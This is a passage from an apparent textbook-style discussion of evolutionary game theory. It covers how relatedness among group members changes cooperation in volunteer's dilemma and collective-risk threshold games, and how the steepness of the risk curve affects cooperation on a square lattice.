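### Volunteers among relatives

In groups of more than two, the effect of relatedness depends on how cooperators are distributed among groups as well as on how closely pairs are related. Suppose a threshold game is played in groups of six and needs three contributors, and cooperators are very rare but each has a relatedness of 0.25 to her co-players. If a quarter of cooperators are in groups made up entirely of cooperators and the rest are alone among defectors, a cooperator's group succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If each co-player is independently a cooperator with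 probability 0.25, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. With a contribution of a tenth of the endowment, rare cooperators can spread when the risk is above 0.40 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann avoided this problem in 2015 by giving each individual a probability of cooperating and letting evolution change it in small steps. Pairwise relatedness, adjusted for competition between relatives, is then enough. An individual gains from cooperating if her own gain, plus this adjusted relatedness times the total gain to her co-players, is positive.

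In the volunteer's dilemma, a pivotal volunteer brings b to herself and to each of the N − 1 others. With adjusted relatedness κ, relatives therefore behave like unrelated players whose benefit is b[1 + κ(N − 1)]. For b = 3 and c = 2, the chance that nobody volunteers is:

| Group size | Unrelated | κ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 28% |
| 5 | 60% | 25% |
| 10 | 64% | 17% |

Relatedness reverses the effect of group size on the chance that at least one member volunteers. Each member still volunteers less often in a larger group, but the decline is slower because a volunteer there helps more relatives. The reversal assumes that relatedness stays the same as groups grow, which is unlikely if larger groups include more distant relatives.

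In the collective risk game, the same change multiplies the risk by 1 + κ(N − 1). With groups of six, a threshold of three and c = 0.1, a κ of 0.25 lowers the critical risk from 0.29 to 0.13. At a risk of 0.5, it lowers the tipping point from 20 to 11 per cent and raises the stable share of contributors from 63 to 75 per cent. The tipping point remains because a lone contributor can save neither herself nor her relatives.

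### Collective risk on a lattice

Santos and Pacheco (2011) argued that networks linking groups of different sizes make it easier for a population to coordinate. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, studied a more regular structure, a square lattice on which each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Half the players contribute at the start, and all players copy neighbours by the Fermi rule.

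In this model, a group's risk of losing everything rises with its shortfall from the target, and a parameter h sets how steeply. At h = 0.1, even a group without any contributors has a good chance of avoiding this loss, while at h = 10 missing the target by one contributor makes it almost certain.

When a group needs three of its five members to contribute, a steeper risk curve produces more cooperation. But when it needs all five, Chen and colleagues found that cooperation took over at a steepness of h = 0.8 and disappeared at h = 10. They call this paradoxical and explain it by how clusters of cooperators spread. Cooperators at the edge of a cluster belong to groups that fall just short of the required number of contributors. With a moderate slope they still earn something and can spread, but with a steep one they lose everything.

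The gains from switching predict much the same pattern without a lattice. For a contribution of 0.2 of the endowment, always charged, a large well-mixed population would do the following:

| Steepness h | Three contributors needed | All five needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Everyone defects | Everyone defects |
| 0.8 | 63% cooperate, from starts above 8% | Everyone cooperates, from starts above 51% |
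| 10 | 76% cooperate, from starts above 24% | Everyone cooperates, from starts above 67% |

When all five must contribute, a moderate slope rewards the fourth contributor as well as the fifth, because four contributors already lower the risk a great deal. A steep slope rewards only the fifth, which raises the tipping point from 51 to 67 per cent contributors. A population that starts at 50 per cent is therefore almost at the tipping point when the slope is moderate, but far below it when the slope is steep. The lattice may have provided the small increase in contributors needed at h = 0.8, but the shape of the risk curve explains most of the difference.
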